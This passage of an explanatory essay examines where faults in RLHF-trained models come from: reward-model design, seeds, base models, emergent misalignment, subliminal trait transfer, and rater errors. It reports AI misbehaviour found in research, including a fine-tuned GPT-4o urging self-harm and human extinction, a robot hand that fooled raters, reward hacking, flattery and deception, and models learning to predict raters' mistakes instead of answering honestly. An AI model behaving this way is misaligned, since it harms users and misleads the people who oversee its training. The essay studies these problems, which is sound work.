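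Developers also have a reason to use the same base model for the reward model and the assistant. *One Bias After Another* (2026) refers to earlier work in which RLHF gave better results when the two matched, and suggests that a reward model's tendency to score familiar writing styles higher may be part of the reason. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models that did not match the assistant, or were trained on unfamiliar prompts, scored well on the benchmark but did worse when used for PPO. A developer who builds both on Llama may get a better assistant, but any leaning in Llama then enters the assistant both directly and through the reward model.

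## The same data with a different scoring method, seed or starting model

Replacing Llama with Gemma changes several things at once, and it is easier to tell what caused a difference when the changes are smaller. Some researchers have kept the same base model and preference data and changed only the scoring method or only the random seed. Others have trained several language models on the same narrow set of examples to see how their behaviour changes outside those examples.

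### Two scores from one language model

Direct preference optimization trains an assistant without a separate reward model, but the trained assistant can still serve as one, because a formula turns its answer probabilities into scores. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares such *implicit* reward models with the usual *explicit* ones.

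The explicit model takes the network's hidden representation h(x, y), a list of numbers that the network computes from prompt x and answer y. It multiplies each number by a weight from a second list, u, and adds up the results:

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

The implicit model compares the probability of the answer under the trained language model, π, with its probability under a reference model, π_ref, which is normally the same model before training:

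r(x, y) = β · ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

If β = 1 and training raises an answer's probability from 1% to 2%, the answer scores ln 2, or 0.69. Christian and colleagues used the same formula, apart from a constant for each prompt, to express the difference between Gemma and Llama as a reward.

Explicit and implicit reward models can start from the same language model and learn from the same preference pairs with the same loss. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) had already found that the two generalise differently. They trained both kinds from two Gemma models and a Mistral model. On new pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. Across five such changes of data, the implicit models' accuracy was 3% lower on average and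 7% lower at worst.

The choice of reward model also affected assistants. Lin and colleagues trained a Gemma model with direct preference optimization, then trained it for two more rounds on new answers ranked by a reward model. The extra rounds raised its win rate against GPT-4's answers from 10.1% to 13.9% when an explicit reward model ranked the new answers, and to 11.1% when an implicit one did.

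### What one training step changes

To find the cause, Razin and colleagues worked out how training on one preference pair changes the score of an answer that is not in the pair. They assumed that the hidden representations stay fixed, so that only the final layer learns. For an explicit model, the change in the score of a new answer y′ to prompt x′ is:

η · g · h(x′, y′) · [h(x, chosen) − h(x, rejected)]

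η is the learning rate, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. The new answer's wording affects its score only through its representation, and the score rises if that representation is more like the chosen answer's than the rejected one's.

Suppose a rater prefers "Yes" to "No", and the model represents "Yes" as (1, 0.2) and "No" as (−1, 0.1). The difference is (2, 0.1). If η · g is 0.1 and the model represents "Sure" as (0.9, 0.3), the score of "Sure" rises by 0.1 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.1), or about 0.18. The score of "Never", at (−0.8, 0.2), falls by about 0.16. The model now ranks "Sure" above "Never", although no rater compared them.

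The implicit model learns something different from the same label. Its last layer has a separate row of weights for each token, and these rows determine how likely each token is to come next. Training on "Yes" and "No" changes only the rows for those two tokens. The probabilities of "Sure" and "Never" may rise or fall together as a result, but their ratio stays the same. Since every answer starts with a score of zero, the scores for "Sure" and "Never" stay equal however long training lasts.

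A theorem in the paper generalises this example. It assumes fixed representations, one-token training answers, and a training set that both kinds of model can fit perfectly, which they do if the learning rate is small enough. On pairs of one-token answers that never appeared in training, the implicit model's accuracy is exactly 50%, the same as guessing. The explicit model's accuracy depends on the smallest-norm weights that score each chosen training answer at least one point above its rival. After enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks every new pair that those weights rank correctly. How well they rank new answers depends on the base model's representations, so the explicit model's advantage is not guaranteed, and where it exists it comes largely from pretraining.

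With longer answers, an implicit model can do worse than random guessing. Training on one answer changes a new answer's score by the sum of contributions from every pairing of a token in the new answer with a token in the training answer. Matching tokens move the two scores in the same direction if their contexts have similar representations. Different tokens that could plausibly replace each other tend to move the scores in opposite directions, so rewarding "Yes" can make "Sure" less likely.

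### Paraphrases, translations and other subjects

Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four answers that agree, labelled as preferred, and four that disagree. Both the explicit and implicit reward models learned to rank these answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers and tested the models on prompts kept out of training, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only 1.9% correctly. Anyone who preferred the original agreement would presumably prefer its paraphrase too, so the implicit models had learned nearly the opposite of what the labels meant.

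That experiment used very few distinct answers, which makes it easy for a model to learn particular words. A larger one used six language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters and three seeds for each setting. The reward models learned either from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, or from RewardMATH, a set of mathematical problems with right and wrong solutions. Their average accuracy was:

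| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

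The implicit models trained on RewardMATH were almost perfect on one collection of mathematical problems and close to chance on another. But the implicit models trained on chat scored ten points higher than the explicit models on mathematics and code, so neither method generalises better in every case. The theory about tokens doesn't explain the implicit models' advantage on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave that question open.

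These results are hard to reconcile with the strict form of the reflection claim. Changing the scoring formula, unlike switching from Llama to Gemma, leaves the pretraining and tokenizer unchanged, so neither can explain the gap. UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI system rather than from people, but the analysis of a training step is the same whoever chose the answer.

### Writing an answer and checking one

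Other researchers had suggested that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write answers as well as score them. Raising an answer's score also raises the probability that the language model will write it. Writing a correct proof is usually harder than checking one, so a model that has to learn both might do worse than a model that only learns to check.

Razin and colleagues show that an implicit model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one and still almost never write a correct answer. For the gap in scores to be at least δ points, the total probability of the correct answers need not grow by more than a factor of e^(δ/β). Suppose the original model has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer, δ is 1 and β is 0.1. Multiplying that chance by e^10, or about 22,000, raises it to only about one in 45,000.

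They also tested the idea on Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. These are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. The implicit models distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones in 99.3% of new cases, slightly more than the explicit models' 98.0%, but never produced a correct route. Two other possible causes, the implicit score's use of representations from the middle of an answer and its comparison with a reference model, also failed to explain the gap.

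### Reward models that differ only in their seeds

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of changing only the seed. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy into a reward model five times. This gave them 25 reward models for each size and task, which let them separate the effect of the pretraining seed from that of the fine-tuning seed.

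On familiar data, the 25 copies scored so similarly that their scores alone gave no reason to choose one over another. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, they predicted which of two summaries people preferred with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. For answers from a chat assistant, the average was 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

The reward models disagreed much more about new answers. The researchers had a language model write 16 answers to each prompt and a reward model pick the best. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers more than half the time, at every size and for both tasks. Random picks would differ 15 times in 16, so the shared training did make their picks more alike. Some of the 16 answers may have been about equally good, but near-ties don't explain all the disagreements. Reward models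 with a different pretraining seed gave the chosen answers significantly lower scores than the model that had picked them did. Those with the same pretraining seed gave higher scores than those with a different one, and this difference remained in larger models.

As the researchers used reinforcement learning to train an assistant to score highly on one reward model, the copies' rankings of its answers diverged further, especially when the copies came from different pretraining runs and the penalty for moving away from the starting model was small. Training searches for answers that the chosen reward model scores highly, so it tends to find answers that model overrates as well as good ones.

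Changing the pretraining seed also changed the pretraining text, because no run used the whole corpus and each seed selected a different sample. The samples came from the same source, but the score a reward model gives a summary may depend partly on which web pages were in its base model's pretraining data.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls this general problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on familiar inputs but behave differently on others. The paper analyses a simplified network whose first layer is random and fixed. In the limit of a very large network, any two random draws of that layer give indistinguishable errors on familiar data, but those errors can differ when the inputs shift.

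### What averaging removes

If different seeds produce different mistakes, averaging the scores of several reward models should cancel some of them. Suppose each model's score for an answer is the score people would give, plus an error that all the models share, plus an error specific to that model. If the specific errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, averaging five models reduces that standard deviation to 1/√5, or about 0.45. Averaging any number of models would leave a shared error of half a point unchanged.

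Scores from separate models must be comparable before they are combined. The Bradley–Terry formula leaves an arbitrary constant in the scores for each prompt, so a median or minimum across models is meaningless if their constants differ. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty during training that pushed the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

They then compared groups of five reward models, known as ensembles. On summaries, an assistant that chose the answer with the highest average score beat the untreated assistant 90% of the time when the five models had different pretraining seeds. The figure was 87.3% when only their fine-tuning seeds differed, and 85.3% for a typical single reward model. A larger T5 model judged the answers. Because it was trained on the same preference data and could share the smaller models' errors, the researchers also used PaLM 2,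 a Google language model that had not been trained on those data. Ensembles also beat single models when PaLM 2 was the judge. On the chat task, the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly when used to pick among 32 answers.

Averaging did not remove every fault. When the researchers trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of its answers written as lists rose to roughly 50% with the ensemble, and also with three of its five members used alone. In the preference data, only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, so the raters showed no overall preference for them. The raters may have preferred lists for certain questions, which an overall percentage would hide, but that would hardly justify using them half the time.

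Summaries developed a different fault. They became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original post. The labels did contain a hint of this, since the summaries that raters preferred were slightly longer and copied slightly more than the rejected ones, but the trained assistant went far beyond that preference. An assistant trained for factual accuracy instead wrote short summaries with fewer numbers.

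Agreement among all five models is therefore poor evidence that raters would agree too. Eisenstein and colleagues also note that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty about responses far from the training data, which reinforcement learning can lead an assistant to produce.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) reports more hopeful results, but its labels came from a larger reward model that stood in for people. The researchers could therefore measure the true score exactly, but their labels lacked much of the messiness of human preferences, so the more cautious result is probably the better guide to human feedback.

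### Cheaper ensembles and later seed comparisons

Pretraining five language models is expensive, so later work has mostly looked for ways to avoid it. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that put several scoring layers on one shared network, ensembles that add a small set of weights for each member and fine-tune it, and a method that averages the weights of several reward models into one. It cites a comparison in which adding small sets of weights worked better against reward hacking (the exploitation of a reward model's errors) than adding only scoring layers. All of these methods share a pretrained network, so they lose the variation from separate pretraining, which helped most in *Helping or Herding?*.

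Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, report substantial disagreement among ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings. The models shared one network and differed only in their scoring layers. The researchers partly trained one Gemma-based reward model, froze its network, added nine scoring layers beside the original, and trained only the ten layers on about 50,000 preference pairs. The variance of the ten scores for the same preferred answer still averaged more than 4 on every test set. The gap between the scores for preferred and rejected answers also varied across the layers, so the layers did not merely differ by a constant.

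This suggests that training only the last layer can produce different preferences, even with a frozen base model and a fixed set of labels. Some of the variation may be left over from the layers' starting weights, since they trained for only half a pass through the data. It is hard to know how much would remain after longer training. The experiment also can't show how ten complete reward models would differ.

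### Path dependence

Training is *path-dependent* if small differences along the way, such as the order of the first examples, cause lasting differences in the finished model. Otherwise, the training data and architecture largely determine how the model behaves.

The reward models provide evidence both for and against path dependence. Fine-tuning on the same preferences did not erase the effects of separate pretraining runs, which it should have done if the training path made no difference. Yet copies trained with different seeds shared several undesirable behaviours. It seems best to treat path dependence as a property of a particular behaviour and training set-up, not of neural networks in general. Path dependence also affects how much a developer can learn from one training run. Repeating the run with a new seed may remove a behaviour that depends heavily on the path, but is unlikely to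 remove one that nearly every run produces.

### Several language models, one narrow dataset

The most dramatic differences between starting models come from research on *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour on unrelated ones. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model then told some users to electrocute themselves and advocated wiping out humanity.

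The data in this research are demonstrations, which are prompts paired with answers for the model to imitate. Other language models often wrote these demonstrations, and nobody marks one answer as better than another. The experiments can show whether models trained on the same data end up behaving the same way, but they are only indirect evidence about human feedback.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used the same procedure to fine-tune eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets, including insecure code and incorrect financial advice. They then tested the models for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and dangerous advice, leaving out questions on the subject of the training data. Two language models graded the answers.

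A model that already behaved badly has less room to get worse, so they measured each change as a share of the room that was left:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.40 / 0.80, or 0.5. The averages over the 13 datasets were:

| Starting model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy (flattery) | Change in ability, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
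| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

The same examples made one model much worse and left another almost unchanged. Size does not explain the order, since Llama-3.3-70B is the largest of the eight models and came second. Fine-tuning alone does not explain the bad behaviour either. For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers, and its bad behaviour hardly increased.

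The results at both ends of the table call for some caution. Ministral lost almost seven points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, so part of its score may reflect damage to its abilities. The result for Qwen3.8-27B may come from the fine-tuning method, which adjusts small added sets of weights. Most of that model's layers replace ordinary attention with another mechanism, and the method did not adjust that mechanism. Adjusting all the weights might give a different result.

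Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset with only one seed. Their confidence intervals account for random variation in the test questions but not in training. Because each average combines 13 runs, random variation in training is unlikely to explain a range from 0.001 to 0.565, but it might well explain the order of the four models between 0.197 and 0.236.

The data mattered too. Averaged over the eight models, a dataset of flattering answers had more than twice the overall effect of one with incorrect financial advice. The researchers did not measure how much of the variance came from the models and how much from the datasets, so we can't say which was the main cause. The starting models had also been through their developers' safety training, which may have included a great deal of human feedback. A model may therefore resist bad examples partly because of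 feedback from earlier raters, which the people who supplied the new data had no part in.

### How far the original model predicts the outcome

If the starting model matters this much, it should be possible to predict some of the damage beforehand. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which questions a given model would answer badly after narrow fine-tuning, mainly using two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters. This differs from predicting which of several models would be damaged most.

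Researchers compared the harmlessness of a fine-tuned model's answers with that of the pretrained version's, question by question. The average correlation was 0.30, or 9% of the variance, both on 1,414 ordinary user questions and on 320 questions about harmful subjects. The fine-tuned model was thus somewhat more likely to do badly on questions where the pretrained model had done badly, but the relationship was weak.

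The network's internal activity was more informative. The researchers recorded this activity for each question before narrow fine-tuning, and used it to fit a simple statistical model that predicted how harmful the later answers would be. The predictions accounted for between 20% and 50% of the variance on questions the statistical model had not been fitted to. So the original model contains a good deal of information about which questions will later get harmful answers. The choice of dataset also matters, because the same model went wrong on different questions after training on different data.

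Zhang and colleagues also tested for path dependence, though not by that name. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping that one would produce a model that learned the advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere. The apparent differences between schedules shrank as they collected more test answers, and no schedule gave a clearly better result. In most of their other runs, too, misalignment increased as the model fitted its narrow data more closely. This raises a doubt about the comparison of eight models, because they were all trained with the same learning rate and some may have learned the bad examples more thoroughly than others.

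### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all these datasets, a reader could see what was wrong with the examples. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a model can also pick up a trait from data that shows no visible sign of it. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those lists also became fonder of owls, although the lists never mentioned animals. The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student had the same starting model.

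A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let the student's weights be θ and the teacher's θ + δ, where δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the two outputs then differ by about Jδ, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. Training the student to match the teacher moves its weights in the direction JᵀJδ. To see whether this leads towards the teacher, take the product of that direction with δ:

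δ · JᵀJδ = |Jδ|²

Because a squared length is never negative, a small step of imitation moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, whatever the inputs are about. Cloud and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a single small step. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher did, its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides the trait, and learning to match the teacher's number lists doesn't necessarily bring the student any closer to liking owls.

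Training on the same lists can therefore give one model a preference without giving it to another. Human raters don't share a starting point with any network, so their choices can't pass on a trait this way. Machine-written answers in a preference dataset might, if the model that wrote them shares a starting point with the model that learns from them.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to rule this out for emergent misalignment, so they added data written by people. From an archive of online chemistry questions, they made one dataset of the most upvoted answers and another of the answers voters liked least. Both datasets made the models broadly misaligned, and the unpopular answers had the larger effect. The researchers used the votes only to choose the answers for each dataset, and the models never saw them. The votes may well explain why the two results differ, but readers' approval of the popular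 answers can hardly explain why those answers also made the models misaligned.

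## Errors taken from raters and errors the model adds

A scoring formula, a random seed or a starting model can give a trained model faults that none of its raters had. But raters also have faults, and a model that fits their labels well will learn some of them. A developer who finds a fault in a finished model therefore needs a way to tell where it came from.

### When raters make the same mistake

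Raters' mistakes do the most damage when many raters make the same one. Suppose 1,000 raters compare a correct answer with a wrong one, and each has a 10% chance of clicking the wrong answer by accident. The correct answer wins by about 900 votes to 100, so a reward model that fits the labels scores it higher. If the wrong answer instead repeats a popular misconception that 700 of the raters believe, the wrong answer wins by 700 to 300 and gets the higher score. More labels of the same kind would only reinforce this error.

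Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, lists this problem among his reasons. He argues that raters' errors are regular enough to describe briefly, so a learning program can pick up the pattern. The best prediction of what raters will choose therefore includes their errors, and a model that learns perfectly from feedback learns a distorted version of what people want. He thinks a powerful system that did everything it could to earn high ratings would be fatal.

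The first half of Yudkowsky's argument about danger is also the best case for the claim that a model's errors reflect its raters' errors. Suppose raters answer 90% of questions correctly and make predictable mistakes on the rest. A model that always gives the true answer matches 90% of their labels, while a model that gives the raters' answers matches all of them. Matching more labels lowers the loss, so training pushes the model towards the raters' answers, including their mistakes.

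The argument only covers errors that raters make. It can't explain texture bias in image classifiers, or why the Llama- and Gemma-based reward models score freedom and love differently.

### What raters believe the AI did

A rater who wants the right thing can still give a bad label. In one early experiment, researchers used human ratings of videos to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but it seemed to be holding the ball, so raters approved.

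Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to correct for such mistakes by modelling what the rater believed. They describe any behaviour by the strength of its features, and a rater by the value they place on each feature:

true worth = sum of (actual strength × value)

feedback = sum of (believed strength × value)

Suppose a rater values a grasp at 10 and a hand in front of the ball at 0. The robot puts its hand in front of the ball, and the rater mistakes this for a grasp and gives it 10. An ordinary reward model credits those 10 points to the hand's position. A program with an accurate model of the rater's beliefs would credit them to grasping, and could then reward real grasps.

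Knowing a rater's beliefs is not always enough to work out what the rater values. If the rater thinks that every grasp they see is also gentle, a rating of 10 could mean 10 for grasping and 0 for gentleness, or 5 for each. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs vary enough, across everything they are shown, to cover the combinations of features that can really occur. They accept that nobody can write down a person's beliefs exactly, but a rougher model would do if its features could be translated into the rater's. They suggest building one from a large pretrained model. The work is theoretical, so it is an open question how well this would work with real raters.

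Raters also have beliefs about what an AI will do next, like the rater who expects a car to handle a cliff road. Dandekar and colleagues simulated the effects of such beliefs on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two cliff squares. Their agent sometimes moved at random, and simulated raters chose between routes based on how often they assumed it would do so. That assumption could be right or wrong.

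When the raters assumed the agent had perfect control and it did, it averaged 7.92 points. When the raters assumed perfect control but the agent moved at random half the time, it learned to walk beside the cliffs, often fell off, and averaged −8.45. Labels from raters who knew about the random moves raised the average to −7.36. But accurate beliefs did not always give the best result. With 10% random moves, the agent earned 1.47 points when trained on labels from raters who knew about them and 3.11 when trained on labels from raters who assumed perfect control.

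In these simulations, labels based on the assumption of perfect control are fine for one agent and disastrous for another. A developer therefore can't always tell whether a label is a mistake without considering the model that will learn from it.

The evidence that real people behave like these simulated raters is weaker. In the human study, one group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it crash, and a third watched no video. Dandekar and colleagues analysed 46 people from each group, using only the choices that people said they were extremely confident about. Those who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video.

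### Inherited, amplified and added errors

An error is *inherited* if the raters' labels favour it about as strongly as the model's behaviour does. It is *amplified* if the labels favour it slightly and the model favours it much more. It is *added* if the labels don't favour it at all.

Suppose raters and a reward model compare pairs of answers that are equally good, except that one is longer for no reason. The table gives an example of each kind of error, with the test that helps most to identify it:

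| Error | Raters choose the longer answer | Model predicts that they will | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | 70% | 70% | Change the labels and retrain. The tendency should change with them. |
| Amplified | 55% | 80% | Compare the strength of the tendency in the labels and in the model. |
| Added | 50% | 80% | Change the model and keep the labels. The tendency should change. |

No single test is conclusive about whether an error came from the raters or the model. New labels can remove errors the model added as well as errors taken from raters, because they can settle something that the old labels left open. A new model may repeat an added error if it has the same bias as the old one. For example, AlexNet and ResNet-50 are both biased towards colour.

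A reward model can also appear to exaggerate a preference that it has learned exactly. If raters choose the longer answer 55% of the time, a model that has learned this exactly scores the longer answer about 0.2 points higher, since ln(0.55 / 0.45) is about 0.2. The longer answer then has the higher score in every such pair, so a researcher who only counts which answer wins will conclude that the model favours length 100% of the time. Comparing the raters' 55% with the probability that the model predicts avoids this mistake.

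The 100% figure still matters for an assistant because reinforcement learning searches for answers with high scores. Even when the scores reproduce a slight human preference exactly, the trained assistant can take that preference much too far. This may partly explain the overlong summaries in *Helping or Herding?*.

### Jargon, lists and flattery

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to trace such tendencies back to the labels. It covers five features of machine-written answers: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers collected 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each question to contain more of that feature. The model then rewrote that version to remove the feature, so that both answers in the final pair were rewrites by the model. Three people judged each pair, and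 the researchers took the majority's choice.

They then gave the pairs to four reward models, two based on Gemma and two on Llama, all trained on Skywork. The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, and in more than half of those about jargon and vagueness. Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people, so on average the models favored features that people slightly disliked.

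The models learned from labels that already leaned towards lists and jargon. In the 2,500 Skywork pairs the researchers examined, when only one of the two answers used a list, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they favoured it 54.4% of the time. An error counts as added only if the labels don't already lean towards it, so this preference doesn't qualify, although the earlier numbers alone would suggest that the models added it.

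Amplification is a better description, at least for jargon. The labels slightly favoured jargon, but when it was the main difference between two answers, the models favoured it much more than people did. Ordinary answers differ in many ways at once, and raters may have chosen answers with more technical terms because those answers were also more accurate. The labels don't record the reason, so a model can learn to favour the jargon instead, just as a classifier can learn to sort by colour when its supervisor meant shape.

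The models probably inherited their preference for lists rather than amplifying it. They chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, well above the 65.5% in the training labels, but people who judged the rewritten pairs chose lists about as often as the models did and disagreed with the models least on this feature. The training labels probably understated the preference because other differences between the answers obscured it.

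The reward models chose flattering answers no more often than people did. Three commercial language models, also tested as judges, chose them about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The 39.4% is a rate of disagreement between model and human choices, not an error rate. If a person and a model each chose the flattering answer half the time, but independently, they would disagree on half the pairs even though neither favoured flattery more than the other. With only three votes per pair, chance also affects the human majority. The researchers counted only which answer scored higher, so a slight difference in score counted as much as a large one. The people who judged the pairs were not the ones who had labelled Skywork. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat all of Skywork's labels as human, but some of the datasets that went into it may include labels that are not.

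The researchers also trained the reward models further on altered data. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference label. After this training, the models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose by 4.7 points for lists and 3.8 for flattery, two features the models had not favoured too much before. Average disagreement across the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

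New labels can evidently weaken these tendencies, but that doesn't prove the old labels caused them, because new labels can also remove an error the model added. A more direct test would be to balance Skywork itself, so that answers with jargon win exactly half the time, and train new reward models on it from the same base models. If the new models still favoured jargon, the imbalance could not be the main cause.

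### Predicting the rater or judging the answer

Whether a model inherits its raters' errors also depends on which rule it learns from their labels. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Paul Christiano imagines a developer who trains an AI to answer questions about the world, using only questions that people can answer reliably. Two rules that fit these labels are to answer honestly, using everything the AI has learned about the world, and to predict what a person would answer.

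A rule that answers honestly and a rule that predicts people's answers give the same answers on the training questions and have the same loss. They differ only on questions that people would get wrong. Suppose someone is blackmailing Alice, and an AI can work this out from hours of video where a person would notice nothing. If someone asks whether Alice is in trouble, an AI that follows the honest rule mentions the blackmail, while one that predicts people's answers says she is fine.

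Christiano gave a cruder example in 2015, in which a video shows only a written offer of $100 to anyone who classifies it as an apple. A system that predicts the labeller's answer might say "apple", while one that looks for apples would not.

In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Christiano gives two reasons why training might favour predicting people's answers over answering honestly. The first is simplicity. An AI that understands the world well already has a model of people, so it only needs to find the part that predicts their answers. To answer honestly, it needs a way to translate its own model of the world into language. Christiano uses made-up figures of 1,000 bits for the first task and 10,000 for the second. If each extra bit halves a rule's probability, predicting people's answers is 2^9,000 times as likely. He adds that there may be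 a simpler way to translate, though nobody has found one.

His second reason is the same as Yudkowsky's. If some labels are wrong, a rule that predicts the raters' answers fits the labels better than an honest rule does. With enough wrong labels, training would produce a network that predicts the raters, even if the network had started with a bias toward the honest rule.

A developer could try to prevent this by including questions that ordinary raters get wrong and using a slower, more careful process to label them correctly. A model that predicted ordinary raters' answers would no longer fit all the labels, but one that predicted the careful process's answers still would. Christiano presented all this as work in progress and said he didn't know whether the problem was central to alignment or relatively unimportant.

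Human feedback alone may not explain even a model that predicts its raters perfectly. Such a model would reproduce their mistakes on questions they had never seen, which is as close as a model could get to reflecting its raters. But if the training labels were all correct, they would fit a rule of answering honestly as well as a rule of predicting the raters. Something else about the model, such as a preference for the simpler rule, would have made it imitate its raters.

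### The debate between Davis and Wentworth

Zack Davis took up the same problem in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Simplicia accepts that systematic errors in human ratings could favour a model that games its training. But she points out that neural networks cope well with huge numbers of wrong labels, and asks why biased ratings should lead to disaster instead of slightly worse performance. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments as Doomimir, warning that he did not necessarily hold every view he gave the character.

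Wentworth argued that raters' errors are easy to learn. A person can see at once that an offer of $100 might affect a label, so a capable model should be able to learn this too. It doesn't need to model the rater fully, because it can learn one predictable error at a time, as the robot hand did.

Davis answered that the robot hand had learned from ratings alone. A language model gets most of its abilities from human text, and developers then adjust it slightly, with a penalty for changing it too much. He expected the resulting model to reason much as people do, without focusing its reasoning on the raters. GPT-4 could list bribery as a way to get better ratings, but it didn't try to bribe anyone. Davis did expect some flattery, which he considered a real but much less frightening problem.

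Wentworth thought pretraining made the problem worse, since human text contains much information about the mistakes people make. He suggested that detailed citations work on raters who have no time to check them, as do falsehoods that raters believe, but that models don't offer bribes because bribes from a chatbot don't work. Davis cited an experiment in which people's opinion of a model's summaries first rose and then fell as researchers relaxed the penalty for drifting, which made the damage visible. Wentworth replied that the experiment still measured quality by people's ratings, so it could not reveal mistakes that the raters failed to notice.

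Wentworth is more convincing on this last point, and it applies to much of the evidence about human feedback. But his examples don't show that a model has learned to predict its raters in Christiano's sense. A model could learn that answers with citations get high scores without representing raters, just as a classifier can learn to recognize fur without representing the people who labelled the dogs. The drift penalty doesn't settle the matter either, because it discourages text that the starting model would hardly ever write, and confident answers with false citations aren't that rare.

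To find out which rule a model has learned, researchers need questions that the raters get wrong but someone else can answer correctly.

### Learning more than the labels contain

Simplicia's point about wrong labels comes from experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Networks learned to read the digits even with 20 noisy labels for every correct one. If the noisy labels are spread evenly across the ten digits, each digit gets two, and the correct label gives the right digit a third. The right digit then has only 3 of the 21 labels, but that is more than any other digit has, so a network that picks the most common label will be correct.

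Random errors in preference pairs have a similar effect. Suppose careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, but a software fault reverses a random fifth of the labels. A then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, of the comparisons. The gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from about 2.2 to 1.0, but A still scores higher.

In both cases, the model makes fewer mistakes than its labels contain. This counts against the error form of the reflection claim, although the correct answer was still the most common one in the labels. When the researchers made one particular wrong digit as common as the correct one, accuracy dropped from almost 90% to about 50%. Wentworth took this as support for the pessimist, since a misconception shared by most raters would make the wrong answer the most common. Another participant in the discussion noted that accuracy had started to fall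 well before that point, so the network was not simply choosing the most common label. Even so, tolerance of random noise is weak evidence about how a model handles errors that most raters share.

A different kind of experiment examines regular errors more directly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, explains the motivation, which is that future models may be better than people at the tasks that people label. OpenAI researchers imitated this situation in 2023 by training a strong language model on a weaker model's answers to questions. They knew the correct answers, so they could check whether the stronger model merely copied the weaker one's mistakes.

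The students did better than the teacher, and larger students generally did better than smaller ones. Wentworth read some rough figures off the paper's graphs for a student of middling size. For 100 questions with two possible answers each, they come to:

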